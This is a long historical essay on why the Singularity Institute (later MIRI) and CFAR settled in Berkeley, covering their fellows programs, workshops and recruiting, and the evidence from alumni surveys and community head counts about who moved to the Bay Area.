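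Michael Vassar, the institute's president, compared the house to a university. Blume agreed, and thought a main purpose of the program was to "seed" a large, connected community that would keep working on existential risk. He wanted it to do more to make its members disciplined and productive, which was close to what CFAR later tried to teach. Blume said this before the program moved to Berkeley, so he was not explaining a success after the fact. But he did not say that the community should live in one place.

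### Who went home and who stayed

Several of the people who praised the program most warmly did not settle in California. The Swedish developer came for five weeks of his summer vacation, worked on the Summit's website and some academic papers, and left with several projects unfinished. The two-week visitor of 2010 left feeling "in the network" and planned to succeed in other fields and donate some of the proceeds. Sotala wrote in his travel diary about what he would do after the program.

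Some of those who stayed joined the staff. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow in 2009, wrote a mathematical paper that year and was a research fellow by early 2011. Louie Helm, who took over some of the computer maintenance from Blume in 2010, became the institute's director of development in September 2011. Luke Muehlhauser arrived too late for the Santa Clara house. He began as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, with no previous management experience.

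Blume helped with a paper in his first summer and concluded that others were much better at writing papers. He then took an internship with Rolf Nelson, whose start-up, Honest AI, was collecting good arguments for and against popular science books. They worked on laptops in the sunroom. By the time of the interview, Blume had given up his doctorate and was looking for a permanent programming job in Silicon Valley. He thought a steady salary would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

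Blume plainly came because of the institute. He stayed partly for the same reason, but he also needed a job, and Silicon Valley was an unusually good place for a self-taught programmer to find one. If the house had been in Atlanta, he might have come for the summer and then gone back to physics. He may have needed both the institute and the technology industry to stay, so the two explanations are compatible in a case like his.

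### The cost of the program

Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 are inconsistent about how the program spent its $15,000 a month. He first wrote that every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, but later that only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who was by then running the program, received it. The second version is probably correct, since it names the recipients and fits Salamon's earlier warning that there would be no stipend. Three payments total $4,500 a month, which leaves about $10,500 for everything else.

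The staff also said that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. If they meant the previous year, this is a large claim. Based on the income figures they gave Karnofsky, fellows and the donors they brought in would have supplied between 40 and 72 percent of all income that did not come from Peter Thiel, including Summit ticket sales. This is possible if a few fellows were rich or knew rich people. The staff may also have been counting gifts over a longer period, or gifts from people who had only visited the house. Murray was describing his own program to a charity evaluator, and neither he nor his colleagues gave a breakdown.

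Blume planned to support interns from a programmer's salary, which could have helped the program recover some of its costs. The two-week visitor had a similar idea, but only Blume's plan required living nearby.

### From Benton Street to Berkeley

In his notice of the last party at Benton Street, Murray wrote that the program was moving to a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". This explains why the program was leaving the house, which was too small or too temporary, but not why it chose Berkeley.

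The institute had not found its permanent location by the new year. The reader who asked *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* was first jokingly accused of being an unfriendly AI, then advised to contact Murray. Martin Kaste's report "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", which National Public Radio broadcast on 11 January 2011, is the source for the statement that the institute's offices that year were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In 2012, a LessWrong commenter criticizing the institute's past spending listed rent for downtown Berkeley apartments among the costs of the later fellows. The apartments therefore probably served as both home and office, and were probably the "temporary arrangements" the reader had heard about.

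In February the staff told Karnofsky that they were considering better living and working quarters. Murray added that the Visiting Fellows Program would end in its current form in March, and that a summer "Rationality Boot Camp" would follow in June. The program had moved to Berkeley less than five months before it closed. In the comments under *SIAI Fundraising*, a LessWrong post from April 2011, one reader said they had heard that the program was moving temporarily to Bali. Another replied that, at last report, it was not.

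The fellows and their apartments moved to Berkeley first, and the rest of the institute seems to have followed piecemeal. On 26 February 2011 LessWrong readers met at Tortuga, a planned community in Mountain View, in the South Bay. A commenter under *SIAI Fundraising* estimated Yudkowsky's household budget using rents in Redwood City, on the peninsula south of San Francisco, which suggests that Yudkowsky was not yet living in Berkeley. Muehlhauser later described the staff before September 2011 as largely separated from one another, and credited a dozen or so staff dinners with making them more of a team.

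### Why Berkeley?

Salamon, Vassar, Murray and Muehlhauser do not appear to have given a public reason at the time for choosing Berkeley over the South Bay or San Francisco. Muehlhauser came closest in 2012, when LessWrong readers again complained about the cost of the Bay Area. He replied that the institute had considered moving, but that "SF" and New York were by far the best places for hiring and for meeting important people, and New York was no cheaper. The board also could not simply send its staff elsewhere. Since the institute was already in Berkeley, he must have meant the whole region by "SF". His reasons apply at least as well to Palo Alto or San Francisco, so the reason for choosing Berkeley has to be inferred from circumstances.

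Some of the community may already have been in Berkeley. A link under *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12* leads to a LessWrong meetup planned there for 5 September 2010, two months before Murray's notice. If readers were meeting there regularly, the fellows moved towards an existing group, and the anchoring claim would overstate the institute's role in starting one. But one meetup is weak evidence, and its organizers may have had ties to the institute.

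The university is Berkeley's most obvious attraction, but wanting to be near a university would not by itself have taken the program out of the South Bay. Stanford was much closer to the Santa Clara house, and the institute had worked with people there since the first Summit. Either university would have been a good place to look for students and specialists. The tax filings, as *SIAI* summarizes them, describe the fellows as graduate and undergraduate students in fields related to AI, and Murray had advertised for outside specialists to teach them new skills without pay.

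Transport may have mattered more. Blume's first months in Santa Clara suggest that a house full of newcomers who could not drive was a nuisance there. Residents of downtown Berkeley could walk to shops and a train, though some trips were still slow by public transport. In 2012 Muehlhauser defended taking taxis to his eye doctor by saying that the buses took an hour and a half each way.

A LessWrong commenter who did not live in the Bay Area put the rent for a one-bedroom apartment in or near Berkeley at about $1,500 a month in 2012. Four of them would have cost $6,000 a month, well within the program's budget. The estimate does not show that Berkeley was cheaper than Santa Clara, and rent is a more plausible reason for avoiding San Francisco than for leaving the South Bay.

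The institute may also have taken what it could find. It needed more room, Murray announced the move before he had settled on a building, and the fellows ended up in four separate apartments, though they had hoped for something larger and more permanent. The institute seems to have been looking for vacancies more than planning to found a center in a particular city. The most likely explanation seems to be that Berkeley had apartments available and a downtown that suited people without cars. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and no known writing by the people who chose Berkeley confirms it.

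## What program records say about CFAR and the shared Berkeley office

After the Visiting Fellows Program closed, the Singularity Institute kept inviting LessWrong readers to Berkeley. It ran two camps in the summer of 2011, and CFAR grew out of them.

### A free week in a rented house

Over the years, Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, according to a 2016 *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this problem.

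The institute had rented a house in Berkeley for Jasen Murray's Rationality Boot Camp, which had room for ten people and ran from mid-June to August. The rental turned out to include a free week at the start. Readers had been asking for something shorter, so Salamon used the week for a "minicamp", announced in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). The institute paid for everything except most people's flights. Salamon received 91 applications within four days and 112 in total, for just over twenty places.

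The timetable had eight three-hour sessions on reasoning, five on social skills (including body language and clothes) and three on existential risk. Salamon wrote that the institute was paying because it needed more "rational, effective people" who could do research, fund it or use their influence. She did not ask readers to move. Participants could book private conversations about their careers or about starting a LessWrong meetup, and advice on meetups would mostly interest people who were going home.

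The minicamp's success inspired its organizers to start CFAR. The articles of incorporation are dated 18 July 2011, six weeks after the minicamp ended and in the middle of the Boot Camp, though the corporation was called the Feynman Foundation until July 2012. Timelines dates the tax authorities' approval to eight days after incorporation. That would be very quick, and the date may be the one from which the exemption applied. In August the institute's strategic plan called for a new organization to take over this kind of teaching. Someone who joined the project in early 2012 recalled, in the discussion *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization from MIRI*, that the plan by then was for CFAR to rely on the institute at first and become independent some months later.

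Salamon and her colleagues therefore chose to make CFAR a separate organization, but they seem to have kept the institute's location by default. The teaching began in Berkeley because the institute was already there and had rented a house. There is no known record of a search for another city, although CFAR could have moved cheaply in 2012. Its three camps that summer lasted three or eight days and needed little besides beds and instructors. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* gives their location only as the San Francisco Bay Area.

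CFAR's instructors were a reason to stay in Berkeley. Salamon worked for the institute, and Andrew Critch had earned his doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley. The first SPARC, a free camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability, also took place on the campus, in August 2012. Several of the institute's staff had developed the camp with Paul Christiano, a computer science student at Berkeley. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), which also made CFAR's name public, says the institute hoped SPARC would help it find "elite young math talent" for its own research.

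Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*, a page about a 2016 grant for SPARC, lists five key organizers: Salamon, Critch and Christiano, along with a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley and a graduate student at Stanford. All but Salamon were volunteers. A camp that relies on unpaid instructors cannot easily move away from where they live, so CFAR had some reason to stay near these volunteers. But the two universities had brought several of them to the area in the first place.

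### The third floor of 2030 Addison Street

By early 2013 CFAR and MIRI were sharing an office on the outskirts of Berkeley that was much too small. When they moved to Addison Street that June, CFAR chose to stay with MIRI rather than set up on its own. MIRI expected both organizations to benefit because each could borrow the other's space, for example when MIRI held a week-long workshop, and they could share printers and other equipment. MIRI also hoped for contact between "our two communities".

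The building was also half a block from the Downtown Berkeley station of BART, the regional railway, and two blocks from the university campus, where MIRI wanted to meet professors and students. MIRI added that the university "conveniently" ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic. MIRI gave good reasons for choosing downtown Berkeley over its outskirts but did not explain why it preferred Berkeley to another city.

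The ranking in logic mattered because MIRI was turning from outreach to research, as Muehlhauser had announced the previous December. In April MIRI (2013) made the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority. It thought Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige than MIRI had. It also expected mathematics to interest academics more easily than arguments about the future, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI.

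Some of these problems were in logic, including one that Berkeley's logicians were well placed to understand, the Löbian obstacle. It arises when a program can rewrite itself. A natural safeguard is to let the program adopt a new version only if it can prove that the new version's reasoning is sound. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system of the usual kind proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it also proves the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the program cannot safely certify a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

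They were not the reason MIRI was in Berkeley, though. The visiting fellows had moved there more than two years earlier, before the turn to mathematics made the university's strength in logic useful to MIRI. MIRI's best example of academic interest did not depend on its location either. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who taught at Cambridge in England, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it on its blog.

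The Addison Street office was more a workplace than a community center, and MIRI asked people not to drop in because its staff kept irregular hours. MIRI soon outgrew the office. According to its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015), it planned to move to a larger one in the same building that October.

### Workshops for mathematicians

MIRI brought outsiders to Berkeley mainly through research workshops. MIRI (2013) reported that the four participants in the trial week of November 2012 found a way to assign probabilities to statements about truth that avoids many classical paradoxes of self-reference. The result encouraged MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013. MIRI expected a typical workshop to cost about $5,000, so workshops were a cheap way to find out who was good at the work before hiring anyone.

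In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser counted 35 researchers at the five workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were assistant professors or above, and almost all were under thirty. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced participants. The new office may have made it easier to meet Berkeley's professors, but few were coming to the workshops yet.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists only Christiano, Critch and Qiaochu Yuan as participants with a UC Berkeley affiliation at the three workshops held in Berkeley after the move to Addison Street. Christiano and Critch already had ties to MIRI or CFAR. In the summer of 2015, MIRI held six introductory workshops with forty participants from outside its staff, two of them at UC Berkeley and one at Stanford. MIRI may have reserved these places for people from farther away, since it could meet local students at any time, but being two blocks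 from campus evidently did little to fill the workshops.

Closer ties with the university came later. MIRI's *2015 in Review* (2016) reports that MIRI helped organize a ten-week seminar series on alignment at UC Berkeley, and that Stuart Russell, a professor there, became one of its research advisers. In July 2018, MIRI's research interns spent a weekend working with interns from the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

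MIRI held one workshop outside Berkeley in 2013, at Oxford in November, hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute. Nine of its eleven participants came from European universities or research institutes, compared with two of thirteen at a workshop on the same topics in Berkeley three weeks later. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on location, though the samples are small and the difference could partly reflect whom MIRI invited. It suggests that a workshop mostly reached people on its own side of the Atlantic, and that an institute based in Oxford would probably have met, and perhaps hired, different mathematicians.

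The workshops did bring in new people. Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications, not counting those from people plainly incapable of mathematical research. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23. The workshops therefore reached roughly a dozen new people in half a year, though some of them may have attended only in Oxford.

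At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher, working with four operations staff. In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired two of the 2013 workshop participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, bringing the research team to three. It advised readers who also wanted to join to apply for a workshop.

Soares had used MIRI's online list of recommended courses to improve his mathematics. He attended his first workshop in December 2013 while working at Google and received a job offer soon afterwards, as he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*. By June 2015 he was running MIRI. The records do not show how far he had to travel. Fallenstein, who was at the University of Bristol in England, is a clearer example of someone who came to California for MIRI. Fallenstein attended four of the 2013 workshops, three of them in Berkeley,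 before taking a job at MIRI.

### From summer program to staff

In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week training program for prospective AI safety researchers, which MIRI paid for. According to MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016), the program produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. The next year's program lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates and company founders to assistant professors. It opened with a four-day CFAR retreat, then a day's rest and a two-day course on MIRI's research. The two organizations had always shared friends and space, and the programs also gave them a joint way to recruit. CFAR taught general habits of reasoning, and MIRI then saw how people applied them to its own problems.

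The full-time recruit was Scott Garrabrant, then a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA. He attended an introductory workshop in Berkeley in May 2015 and the summer program in July, and joined MIRI in December. CFAR included him in a set of case studies of its own impact, which Timelines dates to January 2017. CFAR acknowledged that Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems at UCLA. The two visits gave MIRI a chance to judge him and probably made him more likely to accept a job there. But he was already working on MIRI's problems in his spare time, so he might well have joined without the summer program, and he might have done so even if MIRI had been in a different city.

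Garrabrant was also unusual among MIRI's 2015 recruits because the other three had studied at Bay Area universities. According to MIRI's *Final Fundraiser Day* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire and Critch had doctorates from UC Berkeley, and Jessica Taylor had just finished a master's degree at Stanford. LaVictoire had been to several MIRI workshops and Critch had helped to found CFAR, so the institutions' activities may well have kept them in the area or drawn them into the work, but the institutions had not brought either of them to Berkeley in the first place. For all three, university is at least as good an explanation of how they came to live nearby.

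A job offer did not always bring a person to Berkeley either. MIRI announced in August 2015 that Mihály Bárász, who had attended the 2012 trial week, would join that fall. In December he postponed his start until 2016, and in a review published in July 2016, MIRI wrote that he still planned to come at a future date. Meanwhile, MIRI was paying researchers who lived elsewhere. After its successful 2015 fundraiser, it made "research associate" a paid position for people based at other institutions, including Kaj Sotala, the former visiting fellow, and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California. By November 2017 Demski was on MIRI's staff.

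CFAR's ordinary workshops reached many more people than MIRI's. Timelines lists seven in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017, most of them with about 32 participants, and CFAR had 909 alumni by July 2017. MIRI's research team had only six people at the end of 2015, so if CFAR's workshops had an important effect on Berkeley's population, it must have come mostly through alumni who took other jobs there or moved in with friends. Neither organization's hiring announcements would mention these people, so CFAR's alumni survey is a better place to look for them.

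### A house in Bodega Bay

CFAR also taught outside California. It held its first European workshops in Britain in November 2014, ran a workshop in Seattle in June 2017 and later taught in Prague. In 2015 MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events, which local groups organized themselves. In *MIRIxUW workshop report*, Eisenstat (2015) told the local LessWrong group about one in Waterloo, Ontario, where four people met to read papers on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

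Sam Eisenstat's later career suggests how a local group could lead someone to Berkeley. Three months after the meeting in Waterloo, Eisenstat was at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley, and by November 2017 MIRI listed Eisenstat as one of its own researchers. In between, MIRI listed Eisenstat's affiliation as Twitter, then UC Berkeley, then Google. Any of the three could have been a reason to live in the Bay Area, and the lists don't show which mattered most.

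In February 2018 CFAR announced that it had acquired a permanent venue, which it expected to take over that summer. The venue was a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast about two hours' drive from Berkeley. *AI Summer Fellows Program* (colm, 2018) gave Bodega Bay as the location of that year's summer program, which was still free, and said each participant would join 20 to 24 others. In 2019 *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited mathematicians and programmers to the fifth program in the series, from 9 to 24 August, again in the Bay Area.

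| Program | Length | Participants | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minicamp, 2011 | 8 days | Just over 20 | Berkeley |
| Five research workshops, 2013 | 1 week (3 weeks in April) | 8 to 13 | Berkeley; Oxford in November |
| Six introductory workshops, 2015 | 3 days | 9 to 11 | Berkeley |
| AI Summer Fellows Program, 2018 | 18 days | 21 to 25 | Bodega Bay |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists, 2018 to 2020 | 4 days | About 15 | Bodega Bay |

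The last program in the table, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, was the largest recruiting effort of the period. MIRI and CFAR held the first workshop in February 2018, seven more that year and many more in 2019. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* explains that the organizers looked for participants in groups whose style of thinking seemed to suit the subject, such as programmers who use functional languages, which build programs from mathematical functions. MIRI paid all travel costs from anywhere in the world. Participants flew to the Bay Area, met at the Berkeley office and drove to the coast together.

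Participants saw Berkeley only on the way to a house two hours away, so the city was unlikely to be what attracted them. CFAR and MIRI needed a house within reach of their staff, who did most of the teaching. Acquiring the house also gave CFAR a reason to stay in northern California that it lacked when it rented.

For some participants, the workshop served as a long job interview. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur wrote that the recruiter told him half a week afterwards that MIRI did not want to continue with his application. A reply from MIRI's side confirmed that the decision was based on the workshop. MIRI had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be useful immediately, and had invited him as a gamble. Each such invitation brought someone to the Bay Area for four days, and most cannot have led to a job, since MIRI remained small.

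MIRI held the last of these workshops in early 2020, before the pandemic, and had no plans for more as of 2023. CFAR went on what it called a sabbatical in June 2020 and was trying out online coaching by September. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Michael Blume, apparently the former resident of the Santa Clara house, as a CFAR board member in 2022.

CFAR has since told its alumni and friends that it intends to experiment again. Leah, a CFAR instructor for a year, welcomed the news and understood the new version to be more focused on exploration than on turning capable people into AI safety researchers. CFAR also switched to mostly remote work fairly recently, since its mission page still described it in 2022 as "operating out of Berkeley, California".

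## What surveys, head counts and testimony say about people who moved

By mid-2017, nearly 900 people had attended a CFAR workshop or related program, and most of them never worked for CFAR or MIRI. When CFAR asked its alumni what they had done since, some said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR. Their answers are the closest available source to a count of the people the institutions drew there.

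### CFAR's alumni survey

CFAR (2017) surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and sent an updated version with more prompts for written answers in June 2017. Roughly half did not respond. CFAR wanted to know how many alumni were doing more good than they otherwise would have. Its staff read each person's answers and judged whether the person's current path was "high-impact", whether it was substantially better than the old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Anyone who met all three conditions had what CFAR called an "increase in expected impact". Plans could count if the person was taking concrete steps, since the impact only had to be expected. Donors had to have given $5,000 to effective charities or be planning to give 5 percent of their income.

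Of 894 alumni, 159 (about 18 percent) qualified. Donors were the largest group, with 32 people. Another 28 were working towards careers in technical AI safety but had no job in the field yet and no record of relevant work.

Moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the three strongest predictors. Of the 159, 29 percent said they had done so, compared with 7 percent of the other respondents. The other two predictors were staying involved with CFAR, as a volunteer or at alumni workshops, and belonging to the rationalist or effective altruist community beforehand.

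CFAR does not give the number of movers, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. If half of the alumni answered, there were about 447 respondents, of whom 288 were outside the group of 159. Twenty-nine percent of 159 is about 46, and 7 percent of 288 is about 20, so about 66 alumni said they had moved because of CFAR. If the other half had moved at the same rate, the total would be about 130. But alumni who had moved for CFAR were probably more willing to fill in its survey, so the true figure is likely to be closer to 66.

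On the same assumptions, CFAR found an increase in expected impact for about 70 percent of the movers and 30 percent of the other respondents. Dan Keys, who wrote up the results, warned against treating this as a strong argument for moving. He pointed out that people who are especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might be more likely both to move to the Bay Area and to do important work, so they might have done that work without moving.

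CFAR's interviews support Keys's warning. In July 2017 it asked to interview 29 of its highest-impact alumni and completed profiles of 22. All twelve who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR's staff had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived.

How CFAR rated people is a further problem. Keys was CFAR's research analyst, according to *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*, so he and his colleagues were rating the results of their own organization's work. They put about a quarter of the respondents in the "no increase" group only because they had too little information, and they added a few alumni to the other group after talking to them. The staff could more easily find out about an alumnus who lived in Berkeley and met them at parties than about one in Leeds who had left the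 written answers blank. A sympathetic rater might also have counted a move to Berkeley as one of the "concrete steps" towards a career in AI safety.

The kinds of work that CFAR counted as impact may explain even more of the correlation. Of the 159 people, 28 had worked with MIRI, CFAR or CFAR's programs for students, and 19 had worked for other organizations in effective altruism or AI, such as Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. That makes 47 people, almost exactly the estimated number of movers in the group. The 47 can't all be movers, since some of the employers, such as DeepMind in London, were outside the Bay Area. But if the overlap was large, moving predicted impact mostly because CFAR counted jobs in the Bay Area as impact, and people usually live near their jobs.

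The 66 movers are still good evidence that CFAR brought people to the region, but weaker evidence that its location did. Someone who decided at a workshop to look for a better-paid programming job in San Francisco moved because of CFAR, but might have done the same after a workshop in Boston. CFAR asked the alumni it interviewed what they would be doing if they had never come across it, but it does not report asking where they would be living if CFAR had been in another city.

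CFAR describes one case in detail, that of Benja Fallenstein, whom MIRI hired after its 2013 workshops. MIRI had already discussed a full-time job with Fallenstein, who could not face leaving a doctoral program and found it hard to say why. After a CFAR workshop that July, Fallenstein discussed the problem with a staff member, decided that the drawbacks were fixable, and made plans to join MIRI. CFAR therefore helped remove an obstacle to a move that Fallenstein already had a reason to make.

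### Four hundred people, more or less

CFAR's alumni were only part of the local community. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), a MIRI employee who writes as mingyuan estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The estimate assumes that five people lived in each of about 30 group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and that these 190 people were half of the community. mingyuan rounded the resulting 380 up to 400.

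The calculation is simple enough to redo with other assumptions:

| People per house | Share of the community in group houses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Half | 380 |
| 4 | Half | 304 |
| 6 | Half | 456 |
| 5 | Two-thirds | 285 |
| 5 | One-third | 570 |
| 4 | Two-thirds | 228 |
| 6 | One-third | 684 |

Reasonable changes to two of the numbers can therefore move the total from about 230 to almost 700. The share living in group houses is the least reliable number. A resident can list the houses from memory and guess how many people live in each, but it is easy to forget a married couple in their own apartment. The list of houses may also be incomplete, since it includes none in Oakland or the South Bay. Each missing house of five would add ten people to the original estimate.

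Attendance at events provides a check on these totals. The community sold nearly 300 tickets for its 2019 Winter Solstice, an annual secular celebration. If there were 380 members and no visitors, almost four in five members had a ticket, which is a high share for any party. If instead a fifth of the tickets went to visitors and half of the local members came, the community had about 480 members. Open meetups and parties usually drew about 150 people, and not always the same ones. These figures make the lowest totals in the table unlikely and support mingyuan's view that 400 was probably too low. However, a Solstice also attracts partners and curious friends, whom a stricter count would leave out.

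The houses' locations may be more informative than their number. About four-fifths were in Berkeley, although San Francisco had plenty of technology jobs. If people had come only for those jobs and met other rationalists afterwards, more of the houses would probably have been in San Francisco or farther south. Berkeley may have had cheaper houses, and mingyuan may have known the Berkeley ones better, but neither seems enough to explain so large a share.

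*The SF Bay Area*, a page of LessWrong's wiki, quotes a July 2017 notice about Ward Street in Berkeley by Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and was about to move to California. He wrote that the street was quickly becoming the center of Berkeley's rationalist scene, and that he and others were encouraging this so that people could live near each other. A three-bedroom house was about to come up for rent at $4,100 a month, and he hoped someone close to the community would take it. The presence of a university or employer would not explain why people gathered on one particular street. They were following friends, as the anchoring claim would predict, though the friends need not have come for MIRI or CFAR.

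Alexander himself moved to the Bay Area, although a psychiatrist can work in almost any city. In a survey of readers of his blog, SSC, he asked whether they lived in the Bay Area and whether they would be likely to become his patients if he opened a practice there in a few years. He was evidently considering the community as a source of patients as well as company.

If the community had about 400 members in 2020, the estimated 66 alumni who moved because of CFAR would be about a sixth of it. The comparison is loose because the two figures are three years apart and some of the 66 had probably left. The other members lived in the area because they had jobs or studied nearby, had followed friends, had come for MIRI or had grown up there.

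### Where LessWrong's readers live

LessWrong's readers have filled in surveys since 2009, but the organizers have seldom published figures for individual cities. The 166 people in the first survey reported their age, religion, politics and IQ, but *Survey Results* (2009) does not report where they lived. Data on their locations that year would have made the best baseline, because the institute's house was still in Santa Clara and CFAR did not yet exist.

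The 2023 survey came closer. It had 558 respondents, about half in the United States. Of the 475 who answered a question about the in-person community in California, 82.5 percent had never been there, 9.1 percent had visited for a few days, 2.7 percent had spent a few months there, and 5.7 percent (27 people) had spent a few years. Together, the last two groups give a reasonable upper limit of about 8 percent for the share who lived there, though some of them had surely left by then.

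That share is far too low to suggest that the typical LessWrong reader moves to Berkeley. In the same survey, 66 people said that physical contact with the community was part of their everyday life "all the time", more than twice as many as had spent years in California. Some respondents skipped one of the two questions, but many of the 66 must have had this contact elsewhere.

The survey also seems to have missed most of the people in Berkeley. Forty respondents had spent months or years in the Californian community. Even if all forty still lived there, they would be only a tenth of mingyuan's 400. The pandemic had scattered some of the others, and people who see their friends in person may have less reason to fill in a website's questionnaire. In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the organizer called the demographic answers "our best view" of who uses the site and who is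 in the community, but they probably describe the site's users better than the people in Berkeley.

Trends are even harder to measure because the number of respondents has varied so much. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. A handful of enthusiastic residents could have doubled Berkeley's share in a year with few respondents but made no visible difference in a year with many.

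Better figures are available for effective altruists. In their 2024 survey, 5.7 percent of respondents lived in the Bay Area, second only to London, and most lived outside the major hubs. The Bay Area's share was lower than in earlier surveys, but the movement may have grown faster elsewhere, so the decline does not show that people were leaving.

### Lonely newcomers and lost organizers

By 2017 members of the community were arguing openly about whether people should move, and LessWrong's wiki collected some of their statements. A writer called bendini described enthusiastic people who "make the pilgrimage to Berkeley", go quiet on social media and seem different when their friends hear from them six months later. He admitted the cause was unclear. He was also describing them from outside, and people may stop posting because they are miserable or just because they have found people to talk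 to.

Raymond Arnold gave a more persuasive account in May 2017, when he described the theme of a midwinter Solstice celebration in the Bay Area. He said newcomers kept arriving because they had heard of a community, but found a tiny number of well-connected people whose time everyone wanted. In his words, "everyone seems lonely and sad", and nobody knew what to do about it. The choice of theme suggests that the audience recognized the problem.

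A hub can become less welcoming to newcomers even as it becomes more attractive to people elsewhere, partly because well-known researchers have limited time. If a hundred newcomers each want an hour a month with the same researcher, that researcher must spend a hundred hours a month on them or disappoint most of them. More arrivals make the shortage worse unless they also befriend each other. How many people had this experience is unknown.

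The moves also hurt the communities people left. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan wrote of a "Berkeley brain drain" and thought that local groups might be stronger without it. Asked in the 2023 LessWrong survey what would keep them coming back to a local group for practicing rationality, one respondent answered "the founder not moving to Berkeley". Small meetups often depend on one or two organizers, who are also among the keenest members and so the most likely to leave.

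CFAR's results could easily have missed this loss. It counted 17 alumni as having increased their expected impact mainly because they led or helped with local groups and events. If one of them had left a group to take a job in Berkeley, CFAR could have recorded the new job as a gain even if the old group collapsed. CFAR acknowledged that its profiles could miss negative effects and were not designed to capture effects on the wider community.

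Local groups did survive. In *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), Alexander announced meetups in more than 180 cities, so clearly not everyone willing to organize a meetup had moved to Berkeley. The list does not show how many groups had lost an organizer to California, or how large or active the remaining ones were.

### Jobs, collaborators and founding partners

In February 2018 mingyuan acknowledged that it was controversial for meetups to keep sending people to the Bay Area, but defended the practice. The argument, as quoted on LessWrong's wiki, was that moving was one of the best things a person could do to reduce existential risk, because it gave them access to sympathetic employers and hundreds of like-minded people with whom to start new projects. By 2020 mingyuan worked for MIRI, disliked living in the Bay Area and still recommended that the community stay. That recommendation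 deserves some weight because mingyuan would personally have preferred Oxford, though mingyuan's job was in Berkeley.

The strongest practical evidence was how easily people changed jobs. mingyuan reported having worked for four rationalist or effective altruist organizations, and said the same of Oliver Habryka, who led the revival of LessWrong. Someone living in a city with only one such organization would have had to move for each change of job. Alumni told CFAR that they had found work through people they met at its workshops, or had become friends with participants who drew them further into the community.

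LessWrong's revival is a good test of the claim about founding partners, because one of the people involved was less sure of the claim than mingyuan was. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the project if he had not known Vaniver, another LessWrong contributor, socially. Vaniver replied in the comments that he had moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and would have come only for an organization like it. He recalled that Habryka firmed up his decision to work on the site at a New Year's party a few months later.

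The project may have found its leader because of the party, but Vaniver had already laid the groundwork while living in Austin, Texas, and flying to CFAR reunions and Solstices. He suspected that living away from the hub was a core reason he still cared so much about the website, when others could make do with in-person events. Sharing a city made it easier to meet everyone whose support they needed, but he could not say whether video calls would also have worked.

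Vaniver also considered what would have happened if MIRI had always been in Oxford. He expected that the Bay Area would still have had a rationalist community, as would New York, Boston and Seattle, but that the Bay Area community might have centered on San Francisco instead of Berkeley. This is one participant's guess, though he was close to the events, and it fits the distribution of the group houses. If he is right, MIRI had more influence on where in the Bay Area the community settled than on whether the region had one.

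His comment points to a conflict that neither side of the debate could fully settle. Organizations work better when their people are close together, but they find new people more easily when every major university has a healthy group nearby. A meetup organizer who moves to Berkeley helps with the work there but stops recruiting at home. The move is worthwhile only if somebody else takes over the meetup or the organizer achieves more in Berkeley than all the people the meetup would have found.

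### Dependence on one scene

The people who moved often found work, housing and friends among the same few hundred people. Several times, mingyuan helped try to map all the social and professional ties in the local community, and the result was always a single connected network. Such a network is convenient while things go well, but a person who falls out with an employer may also lose a housemate or have to avoid parties.

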